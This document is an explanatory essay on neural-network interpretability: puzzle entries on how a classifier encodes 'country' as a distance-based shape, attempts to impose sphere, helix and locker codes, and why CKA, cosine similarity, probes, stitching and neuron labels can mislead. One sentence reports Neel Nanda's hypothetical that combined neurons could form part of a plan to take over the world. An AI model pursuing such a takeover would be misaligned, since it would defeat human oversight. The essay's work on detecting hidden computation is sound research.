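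Another solver fitted a quadratic function of the activations and split it into squared terms, one for each of eight axes. The largest coefficient in magnitude was −8.47, and the next was −2.58. A large negative coefficient means the score for "country" falls quickly as a sentence moves away from the middle of that axis in either direction. The axis with the largest coefficient was close to the one a linear probe uses for food, with a cosine of 0.87. The solver concluded that the sign of a sentence's position on the food axis indicates food and the magnitude indicates "country".

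The squared position on the food axis predicted "country" with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.976. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Another entrant described the same layer as an XOR of "country" and "food". They found the axis that separates country sentences from others among sentences that mention food, then multiplied each sentence's position on that axis by 1 if it mentions food and by −1 if it doesn't. A linear probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 93%.

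These descriptions agree better than they seem to. Here is a simplified version of the food axis, with invented positions:

| Mentions food | Mentions a country | Position | Distance from the centre | Position times food sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No | Yes | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | −3 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns are identical because multiplying a number by its own sign gives its magnitude. The XOR appears if we compare each position with the middle of its food group, which is 2 or −2. A sentence lies to the right of that middle if it mentions a food or a country but not both. This XOR describes the positions rather than a relation among the labels. The solver who found the food axis tried to compute "country" from pairs of the other labels using XOR, AND or OR, and the best of 63 combinations matched it only 51.2% of the time.

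The table also shows why the linear probe did so badly. Country sentences and the others both have an average position of 0. A cut-off at 2 would still classify three of the four groups correctly, but the usual training method doesn't find it, because the arrangement is symmetrical and a weight of zero gives the lowest loss.

Perduta's plane adds a second direction to the food axis. His probe still reached 94.7% with one number instead of two, which he compares to seeing a dartboard edge-on, where the bullseye becomes a segment in the middle of a line. The quadratic fit also supports a second direction, since its second-largest coefficient is negative too. In the fit's coordinates, the two coefficients describe an ellipse about 1.8 times as long in the second direction as in the first. The food axis therefore accounts for most of the shape, but the plane describes it more completely.

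The solvers' explanations of how the shape arose are less certain, since we can't tell from the shape alone which is right. One is that the network put two features on one axis because it ran short of directions, though eight features hardly fill 64 dimensions. Perduta instead suspects that whoever trained the network deliberately made "country" hard to read linearly at this layer.

### How the neighbouring layers produce and read the shape

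Just before the layer's ReLU, a linear probe can still read "country". Perduta found that 53 of the 64 neurons had negative values for nearly every sentence. A probe using only these neurons was 98.1% accurate, compared with 47.6% for the other 11. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which deletes the linear copy. The arrangement by distance exists both before ReLU, with an accuracy of 93.1%, and after it, with 94.8%.

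The next layer makes "country" linearly readable again. On the simplified food axis, two neurons are enough:

ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(−u − 1),

where u is the position. The sum is 0 at −1 and 1, and 2 at −3 and 3, so a readout can separate the two groups with a threshold. In the real network, the 16 neurons that matter most for "country" work in much the same way. Each switches on along a different line across the plane, and together they approximate the distance from the centre.

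### Checking that the classifier uses the shape

A probe could find the bullseye even if the classifier ignored it. Perduta therefore edited the activations and ran the rest of the classifier on the result. He moved each sentence towards or away from the centre, without changing its direction or its position in the other 62 dimensions:

- Moving sentences without a country inwards flipped the "country" answer in 82.1% of cases.
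- Moving sentences with a country outwards flipped it in 99.2%.
- The answers for the other seven features changed in only 0.6 to 1.2% of cases.

He also checked whether the classifier uses the same plane as his probe. The gradient of the country logit with respect to the 64 activations is the direction in which a small change raises the logit fastest. Computing it requires no probe or labels. Across the sentences, 97.3% of the variation in these gradients lay in two dimensions, which confirms that the classifier's answer depends almost entirely on one plane.

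The probe's plane overlapped with this one by 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18, so the probe had found roughly the right plane. Less accurate probes, trained from other starting weights, overlapped with the right plane by only about 0.33. Some of the failed inward edits may be due to the mismatch between the first probe's plane and the right one, although placing a point inside a small region is also harder than moving it out of one.

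In a final test, Perduta moved every sentence to the average position in the plane. Accuracy for "country" fell to 50.1%, while the other features lost at most about two percentage points. This shows that the classifier has no effective backup for "country" outside the plane when the plane is uninformative. Perduta concludes that no usable copy exists outside the plane, but the other dimensions could still contain a copy that the later layers don't read.

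### Choosing the shape before training

Goodfire's *Manifold steering* steers behaviour using shapes that researchers find in trained models, such as a circle of weekdays in Llama. In one puzzle entry, which earned an honourable mention, the author instead chose a shape for "country" and then trained a new classifier to use it.

The author tried two shapes. The first was a sphere, on which a sentence has the position

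z = r·u,

where u is a direction in three dimensions and r is the distance from the centre. Sentences that mention a country should have a small r and the others a larger one, and both groups should cover all directions. This is the original bullseye with a third dimension. Putting the two groups at opposite poles would have been easier, but a weighted sum could then have told them apart, so the sphere would have played no real part.

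The second shape was a helix, a coil like a spring, with a tube around it. Country sentences should lie close to the coil and the others farther from it, with both groups spread along its whole length.

The labels record only whether a sentence mentions a country, so they don't determine where on the sphere or helix the sentence belongs. The author therefore couldn't use a geometry loss that gives every input its own target, like the simplest one in the previous section. Instead, the losses compared the whole cloud of points with a sample drawn from the target shape.

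The author reserved three of the 64 neurons for the shape and left the other 61 free. Part of the network computed three numbers for each sentence, and a fixed formula turned them into a point in the region around the chosen shape. Adding a constant kept the coordinates positive, so ReLU didn't set any of them to zero.

To measure whether the classifier used the shape, the author replaced only the three reserved activations and recorded the change in the country logit:

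effect = average of ℓ(z₊, c) − ℓ(z₋, c).

Here ℓ is the country logit, c holds a sentence's other 61 activations, z₊ is a point from the country part of the shape, and z₋ is a point from the other part. If the answer doesn't depend on the shape, the effect is zero.

### What each loss repaired

The author added the losses in stages. Each cell in the table gives the result for the sphere first and then for the helix.

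| Stage | Mean AUC for the task | AUC of "country" from the shape | AUC of "country" from the other 61 neurons | Effect on the country logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved neurons only | 0.9975 / 0.9963 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.9996 / 0.9997 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Spread over the whole shape | 0.9974 / 0.9975 | 0.56 / 0.31 | 0.998 / 0.999 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Separate target for each group | 0.9962 / 0.9949 | 0.9998 / 0.9996 | 0.9998 / 0.9996 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
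| Training on interventions | 0.9799 / 0.9739 | 0.9997 / 0.9940 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 3.08 / 1.90 |
| Further pressure on the other 61 neurons | 0.9674 / 0.9576 | 0.9997 / 0.9927 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 3.50 / 2.69 |

At first, the network trained only on the task. It classified well, but country sentences usually lay farther than the others from the centre of the sphere (AUC 0.20) and from the coil of the helix (AUC 0.12), the reverse of the intended order. The points also covered the shapes unevenly.

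The next loss spread the points out by optimal transport, which matches a batch of points one-to-one with an equal number of target points so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. Suppose three points all lie at 0 and the targets are −1, 0 and 1. A loss that measured only the distance from each point to its nearest target would be zero, because every point is already on a target. Optimal transport must match one point to −1 and another to 1, which gives a total squared distance of 2, and this total falls only if the points spread out. Coverage became almost perfect, but the loss did not use the labels, so either group could end up anywhere on the shape.

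The author then replaced this loss with a separate matching for each group, and added two terms that act on individual sentences. One pulls every sentence towards its group's radius. The other uses the radius to classify sentences and penalises those on the wrong side of the boundary. If the radii for the two groups were 1 and 2, the first term would still pull a country sentence at 1.3 towards 1, while the second would penalise it little, because it is closer to 1 than to 2.

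With these terms, both shapes formed almost exactly as intended, and the distance from the sphere's centre or the helix's coil was enough to identify country sentences with an AUC above 0.999. A plot of the three reserved neurons would have shown a clean sphere or helix, with country sentences separated from the others.

### A shape that was present but not used

The shape still had almost no effect on the classifier's output. Moving a sentence from the country part of the sphere to the other part changed the country logit by only 0.02, which changes the odds of a "country" answer by about 2%. The effect was no larger than before the author imposed any shape.

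This happened because the other 61 neurons still held an almost perfect copy of "country", which the later layers could read directly. The task error was already low, so the gradient did little to strengthen the connections from the three reserved neurons. These neurons were much like the silent neurons of earlier sections, which change a layer's geometry but contribute nothing to the output.

This also explains why imposing the shape lowered mean AUC so little, from 0.9975 to 0.9962 for the sphere and from 0.9963 to 0.9949 for the helix. A geometry is easy to impose on neurons that the output barely depends on. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* uses the phrase "Decodability is not function" for the distinction between information an analyst can read from a network and information the network uses.

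### Making the classifier depend on the shape

The fourth stage added the interventions to training. For each sentence, the author kept the other 61 activations fixed and inserted first a country point and then a non-country point into the reserved neurons. A new loss rewarded a high country logit after the first insertion and a low one after the second, and penalised any change in the other seven logits.

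A second new loss trained only the later layers to derive "country" from the shape. The other 61 activations kept their original values for half of this training. For the other half, the author replaced them with their average over the batch, so that only the reserved neurons' activations differed between sentences.

The two losses address different failures. The later layers may not use the shape even when it is well formed, which training them separately can correct. If they can already use the reserved neurons but the points are in the wrong places, the earlier layers have to change.

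Further loss terms made "country" harder to read linearly from the layer as a whole, because the classifier would otherwise have kept using the copy that was easier to read. The author also restored the loss that spreads all the points over the shape.

The effect on the country logit now rose to 3.08 for the sphere and 1.90 for the helix. In the last stage, the author added penalties targeting the copy in the other 61 neurons, and the effect reached 3.50 and 2.69. A logit increase of 3.50 multiplies the odds of a "country" answer by about 33. Because the author added several terms at once in the fourth stage, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on interventions and how much from weakening the other copy.

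There is also some circularity in this measure, since training had rewarded almost exactly the response that it records. The author therefore froze the finished classifiers and tried other edits on sentences held out from training:

- Setting the shape coordinates to zero reduced the AUC for "country" to 0.53 for the sphere and 0.57 for the helix.
- Exchanging the coordinates of a country sentence and a non-country sentence shifted the country logit by 4.4 and 7.2 in the expected direction, about 90 and 130 times as much as the other logits.
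- Moving a point gradually from the inner radius to the outer one lowered the country logit at every step.

The exchange is the most convincing of these tests because it uses positions that the network produced, whereas the training interventions used points sampled from the target. The first test shows that the later layers get little information about "country" from the rest of the layer. The rest of the layer could still contain a more complicated copy of that information, because the penalties acted only on linear readouts and single neurons.

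### What it cost

Making the classifier use the shape reduced its performance much more than producing the shape did. By the last stage, mean AUC had fallen from 0.9975 to 0.9674 for the sphere and from 0.9963 to 0.9576 for the helix. This means the average share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.25% to 3.3% for the sphere and from 0.37% to 4.2% for the helix.

The AUC for "country" barely changed, going from 0.9995 to 0.9996 for the sphere and from 0.9997 to 0.9949 for the helix. Nearly all the loss was in the other seven features, whose AUC dropped by an average of about 0.03 for the sphere and 0.04 for the helix. The penalties on the other 61 neurons probably contributed, since those neurons also carry the other features and had to change to lose their copy of "country".

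The outputs were not strictly preserved under any of the four grades of unchanged behaviour, so the author's description of task performance as preserved holds only loosely. Like any combined loss, the one used here did not require the new classifier to give the same answers as an earlier one, and the post compares average scores rather than answers to individual sentences.

The experiment also doesn't show that performance must drop this much when the network uses the chosen shape. A ReLU layer can decode a bullseye, as the original classifier did with about 96% accuracy. Moving "country" onto the sphere while holding the original logits fixed would better test how far geometry and behaviour can be separated, but none of these entries includes that test.

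### Targets that training missed

The author first tried a helix with three turns, but the later layers didn't read it reliably under the other constraints, so the final version has one turn. Even that was harder to maintain than the sphere. In the last stage, the helix's points covered their shape less evenly than the sphere's did and lay farther from their target radii.

The solver who found the food axis had less success with a prescribed shape. They first discouraged linear readout of "country" from two reserved coordinates, without specifying a shape. The country sentences formed two clumps with the other sentences in a band between them, and "country" accuracy was 94.9%. The solver then added a loss that pulled the country sentences towards two discs, but they collapsed into a single cloud. Accuracy was nearly unchanged at 94.8%.

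The solver concludes that one can encourage a geometry but not impose it, and that probably no solution meets every requirement. The first experiment makes this doubtful, because training had already produced two clumps compatible with the task.

The solver's other explanation is more plausible: both discs pulled on every point equally. Suppose the discs are centred at −1 and 1, and the loss for a point at h averages its squared distances to both:

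½[(h + 1)² + (h − 1)²] = h² + 1.

This is smallest at h = 0, midway between the discs. A loss of this kind produces a single cloud even when two discs are possible. Optimal transport avoids the problem because it assigns half the points to each disc. The collapse may therefore result more from the loss than from any limit on the geometry.

The entrant who described the XOR placed "sentiment" on a ring, using two reserved coordinates of the difference between one layer's activations and the next layer's. Sentences with a positive label went on a circle and the others at its centre. The entrant designed the architecture so that the network had to use the ring, rather than leaving that to training. The sentiment answer depended on the radius, and the final layer couldn't read the reserved coordinates for any other feature. The positive sentences ended up at an average radius of about 0.87 and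 the others at about 0.02, and the network classified sentiment with over 90% accuracy.

The same entrant also formed the ring in two dimensions of the shared 64-neuron layer, where its radius predicted sentiment with 98% accuracy. But a linear probe on the whole layer still reached 93%, so the old copy remained alongside the ring. Stronger pressure to remove that copy damaged the rest of the layer. As with the sphere, adding a new arrangement was easier than removing the old one.

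### A code whose meaning depends on the sentence

Perduta's own network for the third task has no fixed shape for "country". He used eight of the 64 neurons as "lockers". Three other features (whether the sentence is a question, contains a number or mentions a colour) give eight combinations, and each combination selects one locker. The selected locker holds the answer for "country", a partner locker holds the opposite, and the rest stay neutral.

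For example, a question that mentions a colour but no number uses a different locker from a plain statement that mentions neither. Two sentences that both mention a country can therefore have quite different activations. No single neuron or direction stands for "country", because the later layers must use the other three features to select which locker to read.

As with the sphere, early versions learned the code but kept other copies of "country", this time nonlinear ones. Perduta added probes during training to find these copies and penalised the network for them. He also tried codes of several sizes and chose eight lockers, the largest size that trained well and that the classifier used.

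The finished network was 98.9% accurate on "country" and at least 94.5% accurate on every feature. The selected locker held the right answer for 99.0% of test sentences. Rewriting it and its partner flipped the classifier's answer 94.5% of the time. Setting all the lockers to neutral reduced accuracy to 50.3%. These two results show that the classifier depended on the lockers.

But it didn't follow the intended rule exactly. Rewriting a random pair of lockers that the sentence had not selected should have made no difference, but it flipped the answer 28.7% of the time. The layer stored the code almost perfectly, but the later layers had learned to read it only approximately. Perduta could detect this only by editing unselected lockers, because on ordinary sentences those lockers stay neutral and the classifier gives the right answer.

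## What similarity measures, probes and neuron labels can show

Perduta could check his lockers because he had designed the code himself. Researchers who study an ordinary trained network have no such design to compare it with, so they use general tools that turn hidden activations into a score or a description. We can test every tool the same way, by changing the hidden layer without changing any output. If the tool's result changes, it depends on something that the network's behaviour does not fix.

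### Six tools and five changes

The table covers six common tools. "Yes" means the result always stays the same, and "no" means it can change. A neuron label is a short description of the inputs that activate a neuron. Linear regression between models predicts one network's activations (the target) from another's (the source), so it has two rows.

| Tool | Reorder neurons | Rescale neurons separately | Rotate | Any invertible matrix | Nonlinear re-encoding |
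|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron labels | Yes, under new numbers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cosine similarity | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Linear probe, retrained | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSM comparison | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| CKA (defined below) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Regression, source changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regression, target changed | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

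The entries for regression and CKA follow from properties that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) lists for each measure. The probe entries assume that we retrain the probe after each change and don't penalise large weights. A frozen probe fails even if we only reorder the neurons.

Regression depends on the target's scale because it measures the share of the target's variance that the source explains. Suppose the target has two neurons with equal variance, and the source predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all. The score is 0.5. Multiplying the first neuron's activations by 10 raises it to 0.99, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.01. In a ReLU layer, either change can be made without changing any of the network's outputs.

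No tool in the table gives results that hold under every change, but few layers allow every change. In a ReLU layer, we can freely reorder and rescale neurons, which can alter cosines but leaves neuron labels valid. In the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, we can freely rotate the activations. Rotation preserves cosines measured before the learned scales are applied, but labels for single coordinates may no longer hold.

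### Cosine similarities that the predictions leave open

Recommender systems often treat the cosine between two items' vectors as a measure of how alike the items are. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that for a common kind of linear model these cosines can be arbitrary. The data form a table X, with one row per user and one column per item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, so that each row of B is an item's vector and each row of XA is a user's. Training minimises one of two losses:

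- ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The loss with ‖ABᵀ‖² depends on A and B only through their product. We can therefore replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, where D is any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal. The predictions stay the same for every user, but the inner products between items change from BBᵀ to BD⁻²Bᵀ.

For example, suppose there are two items and training gives ABᵀ = [[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]]. A user who has chosen only the first item gets a score of 0.5 for that item and 0.4 for the other. The two item vectors can point along (3,1) and (3,−1), with a cosine of 0.8. Dividing their first coordinates by 3 makes them point along (1,1) and (1,−1), with a cosine of 0, while multiplying the original first coordinates by 3 instead makes them point along (9,1) and (9,−1), with a cosine of 0.98. If we make the opposite change to A each time, ABᵀ stays the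 same, so all three versions give the same recommendations.

When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, some choice of D makes the vectors of any two different items perpendicular. Each item is then similar only to itself, even if the model makes good recommendations.

The loss that penalises XA and B separately doesn't allow this rescaling, so its solution is unique up to rotation and its cosines are unique. The two penalties are the same quantities that defined Braun and colleagues' least-squares and minimum representation-norm solutions, and they have the same effect on the geometry. Uniqueness doesn't necessarily make the cosines meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether this solution gives the best semantic similarities. They also cite earlier work in which the loss with arbitrary cosines predicted new data better, so choosing a model by its accuracy may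 well lead to arbitrary cosines.

To see how much this matters with fewer dimensions, the researchers simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and gave each item a vector of 50 numbers. Three reasonable choices of D produced very different tables of item similarities from the same model.

One remedy is to train the model on cosines directly, and another is to compare rows of XABᵀ, the model's predictions, which D can't affect. The proofs cover only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers may have different penalties.

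### How CKA works and how to change it

An RSM comparison condenses two whole layers into one number. In the random walks through linear networks, this number fluctuated while the function stayed the same. Machine learning researchers mostly use a version called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks. To compute its usual, linear form:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs, and subtract each neuron's mean activation over those inputs.
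2. Compute an RSM for each layer from the centred activations. Call these tables K and L.
3. Compute CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is the cosine between the two RSMs, with each table read as one long list. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other. Because of the centring, adding the same vector to every hidden vector doesn't change CKA, though it can greatly change ordinary cosines.

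Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a similarity measure, CKA, whose score can change when a layer's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix. They argue that the scale of a direction carries information about training, because gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the data vary more, and separately trained networks develop similar directions of large variance. CKA also matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks where earlier measures failed. These are good reasons to use CKA to study what training produces, but they don't show that networks with different scores compute different things.

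Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove how badly that inference can fail. They take a set of centred hidden vectors, leave a fraction ρ of them in place and move the rest a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original set and the altered one approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · |m|²/s · √D,

where m is the mean of the vectors left in place, s is the mean squared length of all the original vectors, and D estimates how many dimensions they spread over. The outputs on these inputs don't change if the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move.

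Suppose four inputs have the hidden vectors (2,2,0), (2,0,0), (0,2,0) and (0,0,0), and the next layer ignores the third neuron. If we change the earlier weights so that the third neuron's activation is 10 for the first and last inputs, all four outputs stay the same, but the CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.06. It approaches zero as the activation increases, because the two vectors that stayed in place average to zero when the old layer is centred.

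Moving a single typical vector far enough to make it an outlier lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.001 when 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over 100 dimensions. Davari and colleagues use this sensitivity to outliers to explain a puzzling earlier result, in which the later layers of very large networks looked alike. Other researchers had traced that similarity to a few dominant inputs.

They also show that we can move a whole class of inputs parallel to the boundary separating it from the rest. The same linear classifier still works, with the same margin, but CKA can fall as far as before.

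In their experiments, Davari and colleagues trained networks towards chosen CKA values, high or low, without substantially changing their behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues describe one result in which several layers reached scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on functional similarity. This is a weaker standard than the theorem's, under which the outputs can stay exactly equal on the dataset.

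CKA can also stay high after a layer loses important information. In the earlier example, where an easy property explained 90% of the variance and a hard one explained 10%, deleting the hard property completely leaves a CKA of 0.994 with the original layer. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found this weakness in real networks, where removing low-variance directions barely changed CKA even when it made probes much less accurate.

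The same paper proposes testing a similarity measure by checking whether pairs of layers that are further apart under that measure also differ more in probing accuracy. The layers come from different depths and from networks trained with different random seeds. On image tasks, CKA did about as well as orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that brings one set of vectors closest to another and then measures the remaining distance. In the comparisons that Klabunde and colleagues review, Procrustes distances often matched differences in behaviour better than CKA did, but no measure was best in every comparison.

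### From matching information to matching answers

Usable information gives a clearer account of when similar layers guarantee similar behaviour. It is the amount by which a representation lowers the best loss that a given set of predictors can achieve. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for an answer if neither adds usable information about that answer when the predictors already have the other.

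Stitching, which Godfrey and colleagues used to connect one network's early layers to another's late layers, can measure how much usable information one hidden layer has that another lacks. Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.30 with its own hidden layer, and 0.35 when the best connecting map supplies input from the first network's hidden layer instead. The second layer then has 0.05 of usable information that the first lacks, relative to the second network's late layers and the allowed maps. Almudévar and Ortega prove that training the connecting map to minimise cross-entropy estimates this gap.

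A successful map in one direction doesn't show that two layers hold the same information. Applying a layer always takes us from its input to its output, but we usually can't go back, because the layer has discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions and keep the lower score. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models, and for many pairs stitching worked much better in one direction than the other.

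If two layers carry the same information about the input, they also carry the same information about every answer. This also holds for limited predictors. Almudévar and Ortega call two layers representationally similar if allowed maps turn each exactly into the other. If a map s turns the first layer into the second, any readout h that works on the second also works on the first when applied after s. This requires the combined predictor to be allowed too, as it is when s and h are both linear.

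The proof holds only for an exact map. A layer that keeps only the easy property in the example above reproduces 90% of the original variance but can't support the hard task at all. In the experiments, the chance that a stitched network kept at least 95% of the original accuracy approached certainty as the similarity approached 1, but average accuracy is the weakest of the four grades of unchanged behaviour.

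In the experiments, pairs of layers often had high stitching accuracy even when they couldn't reconstruct each other well, so functional similarity doesn't imply representational similarity.

"Functional" here refers to what suitable readouts could get from the two layers. Two networks with identical layers can still give different answers if their existing readouts differ. Conversely, if two networks always give the same output, both layers contain full information about that output, because each network computes it from its own layer. But a linear map may be too simple to connect the two layers, and they may differ in everything else they contain.

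Similarity also depends on which maps we allow between representations. Almudévar and Ortega prove that allowing more maps never lowers the representational score. For example, if a layer has two independent neurons with equal variance and we multiply one by 10, a general linear map from the old layer to the new one scores 1. A rotation with uniform scaling scores 0.60, and CKA gives 0.71.

CKA seems to be a good stand-in for the score with rotations and uniform scaling. Across fully connected networks, CKA agreed closely with that score (R² = 0.937), as did RSM comparison (R² = 0.912). The experiments cover only vision models and compare only networks of the same general type, so they don't show whether this holds for transformers.

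*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the comparison harder by testing on inputs constructed so that the first network represents them in the same way as ordinary ones. On these inputs, CKA could differ considerably from stitching. The paper also points out that CKA values, unlike a stitched network's accuracy, have no intuitive meaning.

### What a probe's success and failure show

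A linear probe that predicts a property on new inputs shows that the layer contains that property in a linearly readable form. This conclusion doesn't depend on the layer's coordinates, because applying an invertible matrix to the activations only changes the weights the probe needs. Claims about cosines or CKA are less robust, because such a matrix can change both.

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the property being probed. In the example with four inputs, no linear probe could originally read whether the first two neurons agreed. We then set the third neuron's activation to 10 if they agreed and 0 if they didn't, so a linear probe could read the answer perfectly. The next layer ignores that neuron, so the probe's success isn't evidence of how the network computes its outputs.

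We also cannot infer that another network with the same outputs would pass the same test, since the original layer produced the same four outputs and failed it. The last hidden layer is an exception if the probabilities are exactly equal and the diversity condition holds.

A probe's failure shows only that this kind of probe, trained in this way, couldn't read the property. If the network correctly outputs that property, the layer must contain the information in some other form, because the later layers use it to produce the output. This happened with "country" in BlueDot's puzzle.

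There is no such check for a property that doesn't appear in the outputs. We can try a more flexible probe, because a larger set of predictors can only increase the usable information. If a flexible probe succeeds where a linear one failed, the layer encodes the property nonlinearly. But a more flexible probe also does more of the computation itself. A sufficiently large one trained on an image classifier's first layer could recognise the objects on its own, so its success would show little more than that the objects are in the picture.

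If even the flexible probe fails, that is some evidence that the property is absent, but the probe may have had too little data or been trained badly. Comparing probes on two layers is most informative when both layers get the same kind of probe, the same examples and the same amount of training.

### Why neuron labels need special axes

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for pictures of dogs and 0 otherwise, and another has an activation of 1 for pictures of cars and 0 otherwise. We would label them "dog" and "car". If we rotate this pair of activations by 45 degrees, both new neurons respond to dogs and cars, one of them with opposite signs for the two. No information is lost, because a linear next layer can undo the rotation exactly, but neither label now describes either neuron.

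A label for a single neuron is therefore informative only if something distinguishes that neuron's axis from nearby directions. In a transformer's MLP layers, the activation function does this by ruling out general rotations, which makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. The network's function does not single out any axes in the residual stream, although training can make some coordinates stand out.

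Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. Many researchers have attributed polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving unrelated features overlapping directions. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. The rotated neurons are polysemantic without superposition, because they represent only two features in two dimensions.

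On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the usual account in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish that account by co-authoring a 2020 article on a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. He writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

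Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One language neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its final meanings look unrelated unless we know the steps between them.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. (A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation, since activations in this model can be positive or negative.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. His 2023 project interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of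 that model's neurons.

Sampling error would shift that 70% by only about four percentage points either way. The figure depends far more on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, so "diy" and "do it yourself" needn't count as two. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Mowshowitz also warns against reading the results as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures aren't comparable.

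Some neurons that look mixed may well have one meaning that people are slow to recognise. A comment on the forum post describes a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system, which somebody who hadn't studied thermodynamics would struggle to name. But this also makes the criterion hard to fail, because with enough effort we can find a description that covers almost any mixture of inputs.

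A label is more convincing if it predicts responses that its author hadn't used to write it. "V shape" does fairly well by this test, since the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October describes the V shape as what the cats and cars share, and confirms that the neuron still detects both. A full test would score each label on a random sample of inputs, including those that activate the neuron only weakly. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

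A network's behaviour doesn't fix the percentage of its neurons that have clean labels. If 700 of a layer's 1,000 neurons have clean labels, adding 2,000 silent neurons that each detect one simple thing raises the share from 70% to 90% without changing any output. Nobody suggests this happened in Qwen3, but because it is possible, a high share of clean labels doesn't show that we understand the same share of the computation.

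Nanda is also concerned about combinations of neurons. He points out that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Perduta's network has a harmless version of the same problem. We could correctly label each locker with the sentences that activate it and still not know that three other features determine which locker the later layers read.

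## Whether behaviour and interventions single out one explanation

We could use Perduta's edits to learn how the later layers read his lockers, which we can't learn from labels alone. An edit can put the network into a state that no input produces, so we can use it to distinguish between explanations that agree on every input.

The difference network for XOR computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). On the four binary inputs, the first neuron is on only for (1,0) and the second only for (0,1). Because the two are never on together, the network's ordinary activations can't show whether the last step computes "at least one neuron is on" (OR) or "exactly one neuron is on" (XOR). We can distinguish them by setting both neurons to 1, which makes the output 2. If outputs above 0.5 count as true, this result fits OR but not XOR. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly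 places interpretability methods on a "causal ladder", a standard ranking that puts questions about interventions above questions about correlations.

### The same edit in different coordinates

Let h be a hidden vector and r the function that the later layers compute from it. Adding an edit d gives the output r(h + d). Now change coordinates with an invertible matrix Q, so that the hidden vector becomes Qh and the later layers compute r′(v) = r(Q⁻¹v). If we transform the edit too, the result is the same:

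r′(Qh + Qd) = r(Q⁻¹Q(h + d)) = r(h + d).

If we add d itself, we get r(h + Q⁻¹d), which is the result of a different edit.

In the two-input example from the first section, adding the edit d = (0,1) to the hidden vector for input (1,0) makes the original network output (1,1). In the altered network, the hidden vector is also (1,0), but adding d gives (1,1), which the readout turns into (0,1). Adding the transformed edit Qd = (1,1) instead gives (2,1), which the readout turns into (1,1), as in the original. An edit such as "raise the second neuron by 1" can therefore have different effects in two networks that compute the same function. The lengths of edits aren't comparable either, since d has length 1 and Qd has length 1.41.

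*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states this more generally. Any invertible change of variables preserves the results of interventions if the interventions are transformed to match. An explanation of the original model then also applies to the transformed model.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction uses interventions to test whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm. The algorithm has intermediate variables, and a map translates the network's hidden states into their values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if editing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding edit in the network. Deciding which edits correspond requires a second map. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that this second map depends on the method and is part of the explanation under test.

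The usual test is an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and record the value of one variable.
2. Run it on the base, but give that variable the recorded value, and note the answer.
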